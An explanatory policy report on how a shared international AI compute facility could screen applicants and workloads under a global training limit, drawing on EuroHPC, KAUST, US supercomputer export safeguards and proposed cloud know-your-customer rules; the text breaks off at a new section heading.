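# Screening Workloads in a Shared International AI Compute Facility

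## What a shared AI compute facility has to decide

A shared international AI compute facility would be a data centre, or several linked ones, that many states pay for and use under common rules. Under a global limit on AI training, states would agree not to train AI systems beyond a certain size, and the facility would supply their scientists, hospitals and firms with computing power for the work that the limit still allows. Its staff would have to decide whether each job is allowed, for applicants from countries that may not trust one another. No such facility exists, so anyone writing rules for one has to borrow from supercomputing centres, export control and the review of hazardous research, which were developed for other problems.

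Suppose a university asks the facility for 500 AI chips for two months. It wants to adapt an existing language model (a program that has learned to produce text) to medicine so that doctors can ask it questions.

### Sizing up the request

Compute is the processing capacity that a job consumes, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, the chip that the EU uses as a yardstick for AI data centres, performs roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second at the low precision that suits AI. Five hundred of them running without a break for 60 days would give

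500 × 10¹⁵ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Real jobs get perhaps a third to a half of the chips' peak output, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so the total is roughly 10²⁴ operations. The request comes to 720,000 chip-hours, the unit computing centres bill by. A site with 75,000 such chips could do the same work in under ten hours, so neither the number of chips nor the number of weeks is a good measure of a job's size on its own.

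How compute is used matters as much as the total amount. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on a body of data. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model for a narrower purpose and usually takes far less compute. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, such as a reply to a doctor's question, without changing the weights. Training a large model also requires a cluster of chips with very fast links between them, because the chips constantly exchange partial results. Inference is easy to split up, since each question can go to its own few chips. A request for one large undivided block of chips is therefore a hint that somebody intends to train a model.

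The university's form requires the facility to make several decisions. Staff have to verify that the university is what it claims to be and find out who funds the research group. Someone with medical and security knowledge has to read the project plan. Someone else has to ask why the job needs 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the university wants roughly three times as much to adapt a model as OpenAI used to train one from scratch. There may be a good reason, but the allocation is also large enough for a different job from the one on the form. The facility must also decide whether the university brings its own model or works on one the facility hosts, and how to monitor the job without reading patients' records. It has to decide whether the university can take the adapted model home after the two months, and whether it can publish it.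 It also has to weigh the request against those of other applicants who want the same 500 chips.

### Why a limit on training creates demand for shared machines

Many developers of large AI systems already rent their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that advanced AI needs data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that the upfront cost pushes developers towards renting. It adds that the most advanced research happens at or with a few giant providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for a set of very large EU data centres puts the investment at no less than €4–5 billion per project. Most states and nearly all universities cannot build on that scale. They can buy computing power, but then they depend on a foreign firm and on the government that lets it sell.

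A global limit would deepen that dependence. Inspectors enforcing one would need to know where the big clusters are and what runs on them, which would be far easier with few clusters than with many. A treaty would therefore probably restrict who may own a large cluster as well as what anyone may train on it. States with no cluster when they signed would be giving up the chance to catch up, while the firms and states already ahead might well keep their machines. The obvious thing for a state without a cluster to ask in return is guaranteed access to compute for everything the limit permits, on terms that no single supplier can withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty struck a similar bargain, in which states that renounced the bomb kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The enforcers have their own reason to agree. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of compute works only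 if many states adopt it, since AI work would otherwise move to laxer jurisdictions.

A weakness of this argument is that it depends on how small a workload the restrictions cover. If a treaty restricted only the very largest training runs, the university could rent its 500 chips from any cloud firm and nobody would need a pool.

Industry experts doubt that many European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays a report by the portal Reporter. They estimate that current demand is about 30% training and 70% running models (inference). Some of Reporter's sources are taking part in the EU tender and would gain from easier terms, and all of them describe a market in which anyone with money can still buy chips. A treaty would change that. But if the split held even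 roughly, most of a shared facility's traffic would be inference, and a screening system designed only around training runs would miss most of what its users do.

### Four things to screen

The facility can examine the applicant, the project, the run on the machines, and whatever leaves the building afterwards. Even a very good check on one of these would not make the others unnecessary, as changing one detail at a time in the university's application shows.

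Suppose an institute that designs weapons funds the research group through two holding companies. The medical project is genuine, the job on the machines matches its description, and the finished model looks like any other medical model. The institute still gains trained staff and access to an approved account that it can use for something else next year. Only a check on the applicant will find the connection. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a client is, who controls it and what it intends to do.

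A university with a clean record might want to fine-tune its model on toxicology data to predict which new compounds are poisonous, so that drug developers can drop them early. This is legitimate pharmacology, but someone looking for a poison could use the same predictions to choose one. A KYC check would find nothing wrong with the university, and measuring the run would not help much either. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a provider can probably tell from billing records and basic hardware data whether a job is large-scale training or inference and how much compute it has used. The provider cannot learn what data went into the job without access to the customer's code and data. They hoped that further research would let customers prove such details without exposing them, but until that works, someone has to read the project proposal.

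A facility can approve a harmless proposal from an honest university and still end up running a different workload. A doctoral student might decide to train a new model from scratch, a thief might log in with a stolen password, or four separately approved groups might combine their allocations into one run that none of them could have obtained alone. Because all of this happens after approval, the facility can detect it only by measuring jobs while they run. Even then, detection is not reliable, and Heim and colleagues list evasion by customers who disguise their workloads as an unsolved technical problem.

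A job can also run exactly as declared and still produce a model that others could misuse. Once the university has copied the weights out of the facility, anyone who obtains them can fine-tune the model further for a purpose the facility would have refused, and nobody can recall the copies. The remedy is to control what leaves the facility, for instance by keeping the weights on site and letting the doctors query the model there.

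This last checkpoint is not enough on its own, because answers leave the facility as well as weights. A chemist who reads a synthesis route off a screen doesn't need the weights, and answers are the entire output of inference, which may be most of the traffic.

### Two ways to be wrong

Reviewers can admit a dangerous job or refuse a harmless one, and different people pay for the two mistakes.

If the facility lets a dangerous job through, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as those living where somebody uses the weapon. The states that kept to the limit also lose, because somebody has broken it on machines they helped pay for. If the facility turns away a harmless job, the university loses two months of work and some patients lose a better tool without ever learning of it. A government that accepted the limit in exchange for access also has a reason to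 start building its own cluster if the facility refuses its hospitals. An incumbent, though, may be happy to see a possible competitor turned away.

A reviewer who approves a project that leads to disaster will face an inquiry, whereas one who refuses fifty good projects will get some complaints from professors. Unless the facility corrects for this difference, reviewers will refuse too many good projects.

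A little algebra shows what a reviewer ought to be weighing. Let p be the probability that a job is dangerous, H the harm if the facility admits it and it is, and B the benefit lost if the facility refuses it and it was harmless. Admitting costs pH on average and refusing costs (1 − p)B, so refusal is the better choice when

p > B / (B + H).

If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the reviewer should refuse any workload with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous. This rule is harsh, and when the potential harm is catastrophic, almost any doubt is enough to refuse. The facility can legitimately soften the rule by counting the full benefit of approval, which is easy to underestimate because it includes avoiding the damage a refusal would do to the guarantee of access, and hence to the treaty. It can also often reduce the potential harm by attaching conditions,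 such as a smaller allocation or a requirement that weights stay on site, and then approve the workload.

Dangerous applications are presumably rare, so most of the applications a screening test flags will probably be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a facility receives 10,000 applications a year, ten of them dangerous, and that its test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff would miss one dangerous application and flag nine, along with about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged applications would be dangerous. If H is a thousand times B, refusing all of them would still be the right choice under the formula if the facility could only refuse or admit. This is why a review board, an expert body for projects that routine screening cannot clear, should take a second look. The burden of reviewing 509 files is very small compared with the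 harm from either mistake.

### The nearest working facilities

A few older supercomputers, such as the one at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, have operated under security conditions tied to American export licences. The closest thing to a compute pool run jointly by many states is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers and share out time on them. Its *AI Factories* page lists 19 AI Factories, which are supercomputers equipped for AI with support staff, and 13 "Antennas", which are partner hubs in other countries.

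The university could apply there today. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), it would submit a proposal by one of several cut-off dates, the next being 11 December 2026. If successful, it would get access to the machines within a month, for six months. Technical reviewers and outside experts judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. A well-designed study of lethal compounds could score highly on all three, so protection against misuse has to come from other conditions of access.

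Eligibility for EuroHPC JU's machines depends on where the applicant is based. Its *FAQs* require a country that belongs to the EU or is associated with the EU's research programmes, and the list for the older machines includes Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Access is free, but users must acknowledge the machines in their publications, take part in dissemination events and write a final report. A screened facility would need to restrict what leaves it, whereas EuroHPC JU's rules, if anything, do the opposite, since *Access to EuroHPC Systems* defines open-science use as research whose results the user makes openly available.

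EuroHPC JU decides on companies' smallest allocations within two working days, after an eligibility check and a technical check. Its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers companies up to 50,000 chip-hours, with approval in four working days. Larger requests fall under the Large Scale mode in *AI Factories Access Calls*. A company making the university's request would need that mode, because it would be asking for more than fourteen times the Fast Lane limit. A careful review for weapons risk would hardly fit into four days, so a facility that screens workloads would have to decide which small jobs can skip it.

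AI gigafactories are the larger successors to the AI Factories, and nobody has built one yet. The amended EuroHPC Regulation gave them a legal basis and has been in force since 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). On 30 July, EuroHPC JU opened a tender for up to seven. Its specifications include four medium sites, growing from at least 25,000 to at least 75,000 H100-equivalent chips, and three large ones, growing from 40,000 to 100,000. JUPITER, the strongest existing AI Factory, has about 24,000.

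Bidders have been slow to appear. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that no offers had come in and that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. EuroHPC JU then gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November it moved the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Of the €5 billion that the EU itself may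 contribute, only the first €1 billion is firm; the rest depends on the next EU budget.

Parts of the plan resemble an international pool. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time jointly, and those without their own site can buy from sites elsewhere. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a consortium that wants to spread a single gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

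The screening rules focus on the user. Operators must screen requests for access. They also need approval from the Public Governance Body that oversees each site before they sign with users from outside the EU who might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. EuroHPC JU extends the screening duty to capacity that cloud firms lease and resell, which closes a loophole. Dual-use work, meaning work with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful applications, is allowed if the operator adds security measures. Unlike a global limit on the size of training runs, the specifications favor large ones. Where public buyers need it, operators should try to give the training of very large models priority and a single undivided block of chips.

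A pooled facility could copy the rule on resold capacity almost word for word. The test for foreign users would be harder to copy because it depends on whether a user threatens the interests of the Union, and the members of a worldwide pool, some of them rivals, would have no such common interest.

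## How shared supercomputers have been screened since the 1980s

For about forty years, the United States has decided which foreign scientists may use powerful American computers, and for what. In the 1980s and 1990s, its officials worried that a supercomputer would help the buyer design nuclear weapons and missiles. They couldn't take a machine back once it was running in another country, so they attached conditions to the sale. Those conditions are the closest thing to a track record for screening workloads, but the record is patchy, and most of the people quoted in it had a stake in the outcome.

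### A weather computer for India

In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, American and Indian negotiators reached a tentative agreement on the sale of a $15 million supercomputer. India wanted it to forecast the monsoon. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Weaker computers needed more than 150 hours, by which time most of the ten days had passed. But the machine could also help design a nuclear weapon, and India had already exploded a nuclear device. Officials in Washington also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

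The talks had stalled over safeguards. The Americans wanted their own people to operate the computer and the right to inspect it without warning, and India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. The terms of the deal were secret, but the Monitor reported a widespread belief that Washington had dropped both demands. Even if it had, it kept strong control of the machine. *Fray over Cray*, by Martin and Raghuram, describes a Cray X-MP of limited power that went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct US security until 1994. The United States barred its use for space and nuclear research.

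In the one reported case of the guards turning somebody away, aeronautical engineers asked to use the weather computer for urgent calculations on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and were refused. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) relays the case from a May 1992 Times of India story. Auerbach heard about the story from officials at Cray Research, the machine's maker, who were trying to sell India a second computer and wanted to show that safeguards worked. The Indian press had presented the refusal as American highhandedness, so both the company and the press had a reason to make it sound firm.

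Even if the story is accurate, the engineers seem to have said openly what they wanted the machine for. Their case suggests that a guard can stop an outsider who asks for something plainly off limits, but not that anyone would have noticed an approved user submitting a missile calculation as a weather job.

The second sale failed. Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the US government spent two years arguing over how to prevent its diversion to weapons work, and India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then India had spent about $10 million on its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, easily bought computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and India could use it in its nuclear programme without restriction.

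Cray complained that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a think tank that campaigned against such sales, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. His view has some merit, because the Param was not a full replacement. Martin and Raghuram quote a former Param engineer, by then working for Cray's new partner, who claimed that it gave inexact results on the weather centre's program, though Param's developers disputed this. The head of computing at India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computers, told them that the centre still wanted a Cray for high-speed jobs.

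The refusal probably delayed India, and it moved the work to machines that Americans could not screen. A pooled facility would face the same tradeoff whenever it refused a state that could build its own computers, unless the facility's treaty prevented the state from doing so.

### A network of Israeli universities

In November 1994 the United States approved a set of computer sales to Israel, including a Cray for a network connecting the country's leading universities. This case is closer to a shared AI facility than the Indian one, since the machine had many users at many institutions and no single purpose. The account comes from *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, published by Milhollin's Wisconsin Project. The group opposed such sales and the article relies heavily on unnamed officials, so it may give the critics more weight than the government did, though it reports the case for the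 sales in some detail.

Five agencies argued for months over whether to allow the sale of the Cray. At working level, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency voted against it, while the Commerce and State Departments supported it. The agencies also split over several smaller machines meant for individual universities. In a more senior committee, the Energy Department changed its vote to yes on the Cray and no on the smaller machines. It reasoned that university scientists who wanted to work on atomic bombs were less likely to be detected using a small computer in their own building than a shared one. The National Security Council, which advises the president, then decided in favour of the Cray sale.

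The Energy Department's argument is probably the best one for pooling compute, but it holds only if someone monitors the shared machine. Cray said its staff would always have access to the machine, but admitted that they would not monitor it constantly and could not disable it if someone misused it. A company spokesman said the US government would know about any large, suspicious calculation and could ask the Israeli government for a copy. That would have left Israel to decide whether to hand over evidence against itself.

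The smaller machines were exported as well. Based on the speed ratings listed by the Wisconsin Project, seven of them together had about three-quarters of the capacity of the two largest machines, so a scientist with something to hide could still use the less visible ones.

Critics also raised a problem that better monitoring would not have solved. The terms allowed Israel to design aircraft on the Cray, but designing an aircraft, like designing a missile, means computing how air flows around a shape. The critics said that even an expert would find it nearly impossible to tell the two calculations apart, or at least to do so with enough confidence to support a diplomatic protest.

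Because the United States allowed aircraft design in general, it could not refuse individual airflow jobs on suspicion. It could only accuse the other government of breaking its word, which requires something close to proof. It could have required approval for each airflow job, but that would have slowed down a lot of ordinary engineering.

### The American safeguard plan

The US government later put its conditions into a standard document. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, and its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* describes the system after a rule change in April 2006. Anyone applying to export a high-performance computer to a "Tier III" country, BIS's category for destinations of greater concern, had to supply a safeguard plan signed by the buyer. Most commercial buyers only had to certify that they would not misuse the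 machine. Universities and government laboratories could expect the full set of clauses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* shows what a buyer would sign, using a fictional company that wants to forecast underwater weather. The buyer promises to use the computer only for activities that BIS has approved. It also promises not to use it for nuclear explosives, missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, chemical and biological weapons plants, or national security work that the exporting country's government has not authorised. The buyer may not move or upgrade the computer without permission.

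The buyer's own security staff do most of the policing. They monitor the machine round the clock and decide which users are acceptable. They inspect programs "as necessary" and remove any that the licence doesn't allow. They also check the usage logs and keep them for at least two years for BIS to review.

The clause on remote use requires authorisation from BIS for "computational access", which it defines as creating, loading or executing a program. The definition excludes retrieving stored data or sending transactions to an approved program, as a bank clerk does. This was sensible when the danger lay in people running their own code, but it would work badly for AI inference. Someone who types questions into a model that the facility hosts creates no program and loads none, so by analogy with the bank clerk they would need no authorisation, even if the answers helped them make a poison.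 A modern version of the clause would have to cover what users can obtain from an approved program as well as what they can run.

Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computer at all without permission from the US government. Commercial buyers faced a milder rule that only barred them from letting these nationals write programs. The rule was based on citizenship, so it would have excluded a Sudanese climate scientist whose work raised no concerns.

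Finally, the buyer agrees to physical inspection on short notice. American inspectors may analyse any software that has run on the computer, compare current and archived logs with the licence, and check that every user is acceptable. India rejected similar terms in 1986 as an infringement of its sovereignty. The sample plan sets no schedule for inspections and no minimum number of programs for the buyer's staff to examine. Such a plan records what the buyer promised, which may differ from what anyone checked. Inspecting programs also does not solve the airflow problem, since an inspector could read every line of a fluid dynamics program and still not know whose wing or warhead the user meant to model.

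### KAUST's two sets of rules

KAUST, the Saudi university whose supercomputers came with American licence conditions, publishes far more of its rules than India or Israel did. Its main machine is Shaheen III, and it has a smaller cluster, Ibex. KAUST changed its rules in October 2024, which allows a comparison of two approaches at one institution.

KAUST's *Terms & Conditions of Usage* (2024), dated 7 March, limited all its systems to eleven fields of research. Seven months later, KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) replaced this limit with different rules for different machines.

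| | March 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shaheen III | Eleven fields, among them solar energy, desalination, crops, Red Sea ecology, and "modelling and visualisation" | A much longer list for the part with ordinary processors (CPUs), adding fluid dynamics, particle transport, data science, health, microbiology, and industrial and economic development |
| Ibex | The same eleven fields | Any research that university policy and export rules allow |
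| Outside users | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Tiers 1 and 3, the only two tiers on the list |
| Names on the US government's screening list | No access | No access, except that a committee may admit those on the "Unverified List" alone |
| Prohibited work | National security and intelligence, weapons, missiles and drones that can carry them, certain nuclear sites, plants for chemical or biological weapons | The same, with military work added |

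The country tiers come from American export rules and are less strict than they sound. Tier 3 in the October text includes China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and Saudi Arabia itself, as well as Libya and Sudan, whose nationals the BIS sample had barred. The appendix lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria outside both tiers.

An outside group needs several approvals before it can run anything on Shaheen III. Its organisation first names the senior researchers who may propose projects and sends a signed letter, using the wording in KAUST's *Organisational Access Application* (2024). In the letter, the organisation promises not to use the machine for intelligence work, weapons, rockets, drones or satellites. The accompanying terms are less strict, as they bar drones and rockets only if they can deliver weapons and do not mention satellites. Each user then applies individually, the group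 submits a project proposal, and KAUST checks the users and the organisation against the screening list. Once the project is running, its leader must report at least every three months on all activity since the last report, progress against the plan, the expected end date and any further resources needed.

KAUST's *Development Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025) requires the citizenship of every investigator, the name, owner and function of each program they intend to run, and the size and length of a typical job. These details are enough to notice later if a project is running something else. Applicants also answer seven yes-or-no questions on subjects such as military research and sponsors who restrict publication. KAUST also asks how they will publish, because American export rules treat research meant for open publication more leniently. For a facility worried about hazardous results,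 this leniency is backwards, because open publication would spread a dangerous finding.

Much of the review at KAUST concerns whether a project will use the Shaheen III supercomputer well. *Shaheen III Access* (Hadri, 2025) describes the process for the university's own staff. KAUST's computing specialists check whether a large project is technically ready, other reviewers judge the science, and a committee that meets monthly decides. Projects of up to 2 million processor-core hours skip the scientific review and the committee. Someone else presumably checks for export problems. A KAUST job advertisement on a recruitment site describes a compliance manager who screens Shaheen III users against government lists and reads research proposals for export concerns. The advertisement is evidence that KAUST wanted such a manager, but it does not show how many proposals the manager has stopped.

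### The newer chips

The October 2024 rules for Shaheen III, under which a Chinese scientist could be eligible for access, apply only to its CPU partition. KAUST has since added 2,800 Nvidia chips of the kind AI developers use, each combining a CPU with an H100 GPU, and set separate conditions for them. KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU* tells users to connect through a private network when off campus and to work through a virtual desktop. Access is restricted while a user is travelling in a "D:5" country, the US category for countries under its arms embargo, which includes China and Russia. Even a Saudi professor at a conference in Beijing may therefore be unable to use the GPUs.

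Each user can use up to 64 GPUs at once. To get more, they must justify the request and show that the program runs efficiently at the larger size. Running for 60 days at a third to a half of their peak speed, 64 of these chips would perform between 1.1 and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or up to about half of what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3. The limit seems meant to share the machine among users, since applicants can exceed it by showing that they will use the extra chips efficiently. A developer of a large AI model could show this more easily than most scientists.

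Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) gives the fullest description of the security arrangements, though the firm has an interest in them. It discloses that it is the security consultant the Commerce Department approved for this machine, and its paper recommends giving such consultants a permanent role. The licence thus put an outside firm between the university and the American government, which the older safeguard plans did not do. The paper reports that KAUST adapted a review committee dating from 2009 to cover controls on AI models, end-use screening and data governance, as the export licence required. As evidence that the arrangement works, the firm cites the machine's rank of 22nd in the world and the research done on it, but neither would look any different if somebody were misusing a few hundred chips.

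KAUST took a simpler approach to a group of 128 GPUs that it offers through the cloud. *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) allows only KAUST's own staff and students to apply, bars outside collaborators from taking part even informally, and contains no list of fields. The university approves each user by name and logs what they do. These rules are easy to enforce, but they would not work for an international pool, because its purpose is to admit outsiders.

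### Permitted fields and prohibited uses

All these rules combine two kinds of list. A permitted list names the work that users may do and excludes everything else, while a prohibited list names the work they may not do and allows the rest. The lists differ mainly in how reviewers treat a job that nobody can classify. Reviewers using a permitted list refuse the job, which blocks some harmless research, while those using a prohibited list admit it and accept the risk that it is harmful.

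The permitted list worked best in New Delhi, where weather forecasting was the only entry. The guards didn't have to decide whether a combat aircraft was defensive, or whether an airflow calculation was really for a missile, because neither was on the list. Israel's universities had no such narrow purpose, and once aircraft design was allowed, those judgments were necessary again.

KAUST's experience suggests that a permitted list tends to broaden on a machine that serves a whole university. Its eleven fields of March 2024 already included "modelling and visualisation", a method used in almost any science, which could cover research on missiles as well as reefs. The October list is broader still. It includes, for example, particle transport, the family of calculations that tracks neutrons through a reactor or a warhead. The broader the list gets, the more KAUST must rely on its prohibitions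 to exclude work, and for Ibex it has dropped the permitted list altogether.

Prohibitions have a weakness too, because nearly all of them describe a purpose. Reviewers can apply them to someone who admits to building a weapon, or whose employer builds weapons, but they can't determine a purpose from the program itself. KAUST and BIS therefore rely heavily on knowing the user. In October 2024, KAUST also reserved the right to refuse anyone it learns is supporting military or intelligence work, whatever their project.

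A pooled AI facility could still use a permitted list for its routine traffic if the entries were narrow. Staff can check an entry such as "forecasting rainfall with this program, at up to this many chip-hours", but not one that just says "climate". Jobs on the list could go through quickly, and the rest would go to people who can ask questions. The medical university from the previous section shows why the questions matter. Its language model for doctors fits none of KAUST's March fields except the catch-all for modelling, but fits easily under health or data science on the October list. The same is true of the toxicology model that could help someone choose a poison. The prohibited list would not catch that model either, because the university has no wish to make a weapon.

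For a facility operating under a global limit on training, the larger gap is that none of these lists mentions job size. The safeguard plan caps the computer's power but lets users devote all of it to one approved calculation. On a machine governed by KAUST's October list, a user training a frontier-scale model could truthfully enter "data science and engineering" as the field, and the prohibited list would not bar the job if the model had no military purpose.

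## Vetting the people and organisations that apply

Lists of permitted and prohibited workloads are of little use unless the facility knows who is applying. Banks have the most developed routine for establishing this, the know-your-customer check, and a compute facility could copy most of it. The main difference is that a bank checks where money comes from, while the facility also has to know what the applicant will do with the chips.

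### The check, step by step

Staff first verify the medical university's identity. They ask for its founding documents, registered address, tax number and a list of its senior managers, then check these against a government registry. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banking rules to firms that rent out AI chips. They would also collect the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official ID number of key personnel. Staff need such details when they compare names with a sanctions list, because thousands of people may have the same name as someone on it. A date and place of birth will usually rule out the wrong people within a minute.

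Staff would next check who owns and controls the applicant. This should reveal cases such as a weapons institute that owns the applicant through two holding companies. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. A public university usually has no owners, so staff would instead ask who funds the research group and who can appoint or dismiss its head.

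Staff then compare the organisation, its owners and its users with lists of restricted parties. American firms use several. The Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals" names people and bodies that Americans may not deal with, and the Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

In the fourth step, staff check whether the stated purpose fits the applicant. They judge later whether the science is dangerous. A medical language model is an obvious fit for a university with a teaching hospital but not for a furniture importer with two employees. Egan and Heim concede that a provider will struggle to verify stated purposes, because privacy is a selling point for cloud firms and some have made it technically impossible for themselves to see a customer's data.

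Staff use all this to assign a risk tier. Most applicants would get an account, some would have to answer more questions, and a few would go to the review board. Egan and Heim suggest several signs of high risk, including funding from an unclear source, large data flows to or from a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. Another is a director who currently holds a post at a research institution in a country of concern. That sign would flag many ordinary scientists with joint appointments, so it justifies asking a question but is a poor reason to refuse.

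The facility has to repeat the check while the project runs, because companies change hands and research groups take on new members. Comparing names with updated lists is easy enough to do every night. A new shareholder, a new user or a request for more chips should trigger a new review.

### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require these checks only for customers using about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. They argued that very few firms would reach this threshold and that all of them could afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider could track each customer's use from its billing records. It would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and then 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached 100% without being checked. It would also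 report high-risk customers to the government, which could order it to stop serving them.

There is a good case for doing this through rented chips, because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

The threshold would not suit a pooled facility, though. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times what the medical university wants. If a facility refuses frontier-scale training, nearly all its lawful applicants will fall below the threshold, and it will check hardly any of them. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme does not cover inference, or smaller models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They also suggest combining it with light checks on all cloud customers. This tiered version would suit a pooled facility better, provided the depth of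 the check depends on the kind of work as well as its size.

Egan and Heim warn that customers can evade published thresholds, as they have in banking. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers began to split their deposits across accounts and days, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise split a project among several providers. The providers could catch this by comparing customers, but American competition law may restrict what rivals tell each other. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. A pool would need something similar if its users could also rent chips from commercial clouds.

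According to Egan and Heim, banks ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. A compute pool's member states would need a similar penalty for a site that approves its own country's applicants without proper checks.

### What became of the American rules

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms and their foreign resellers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those using the service to train large AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could also have imposed prohibitions or conditions on customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Providers would have had to certify their programmes every year and would have faced civil and criminal penalties for violations,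 according to Clifford Chance's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). The identity checks would have covered far smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, but only foreign ones.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, objected that the definition of covered services had no coherent scope, that the department had not explained what a compliant "risk-based" programme would look like, and that the rule did not account for which firms have access to customer information.

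The proposal seems to have gone no further. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025. The other, a 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of American servers, was still in effect as of a March 2026 notice on govinfo, the US government's document site. The department could therefore probably revive the identity checks more easily than the reports on AI training.

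Congress has concentrated on whether Chinese firms can rent chips that they are barred from buying. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS extend its export controls to remote use of American technology. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions on remote access. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

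BIS issued an interim rule before Congress acted. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. The rule does not limit how long a company can use the chips, so a company could stay just under the threshold for a year and perform around 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps half of what it took to train GPT-4.

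The test is where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a centre cannot or will not provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping. The rule also covers chips already in place if the centre later starts serving such customers. A pooled facility with American chips would have to show its customer files to its suppliers. It would also need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the limit, even if China were a paying member.

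The law on renting out computing capacity is disputed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling such capacity was not an export, because the seller sends nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023. A pool that relied on one government's reading of its own law could discover years later that it had admitted users unlawfully.

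### How AI developers vet their users

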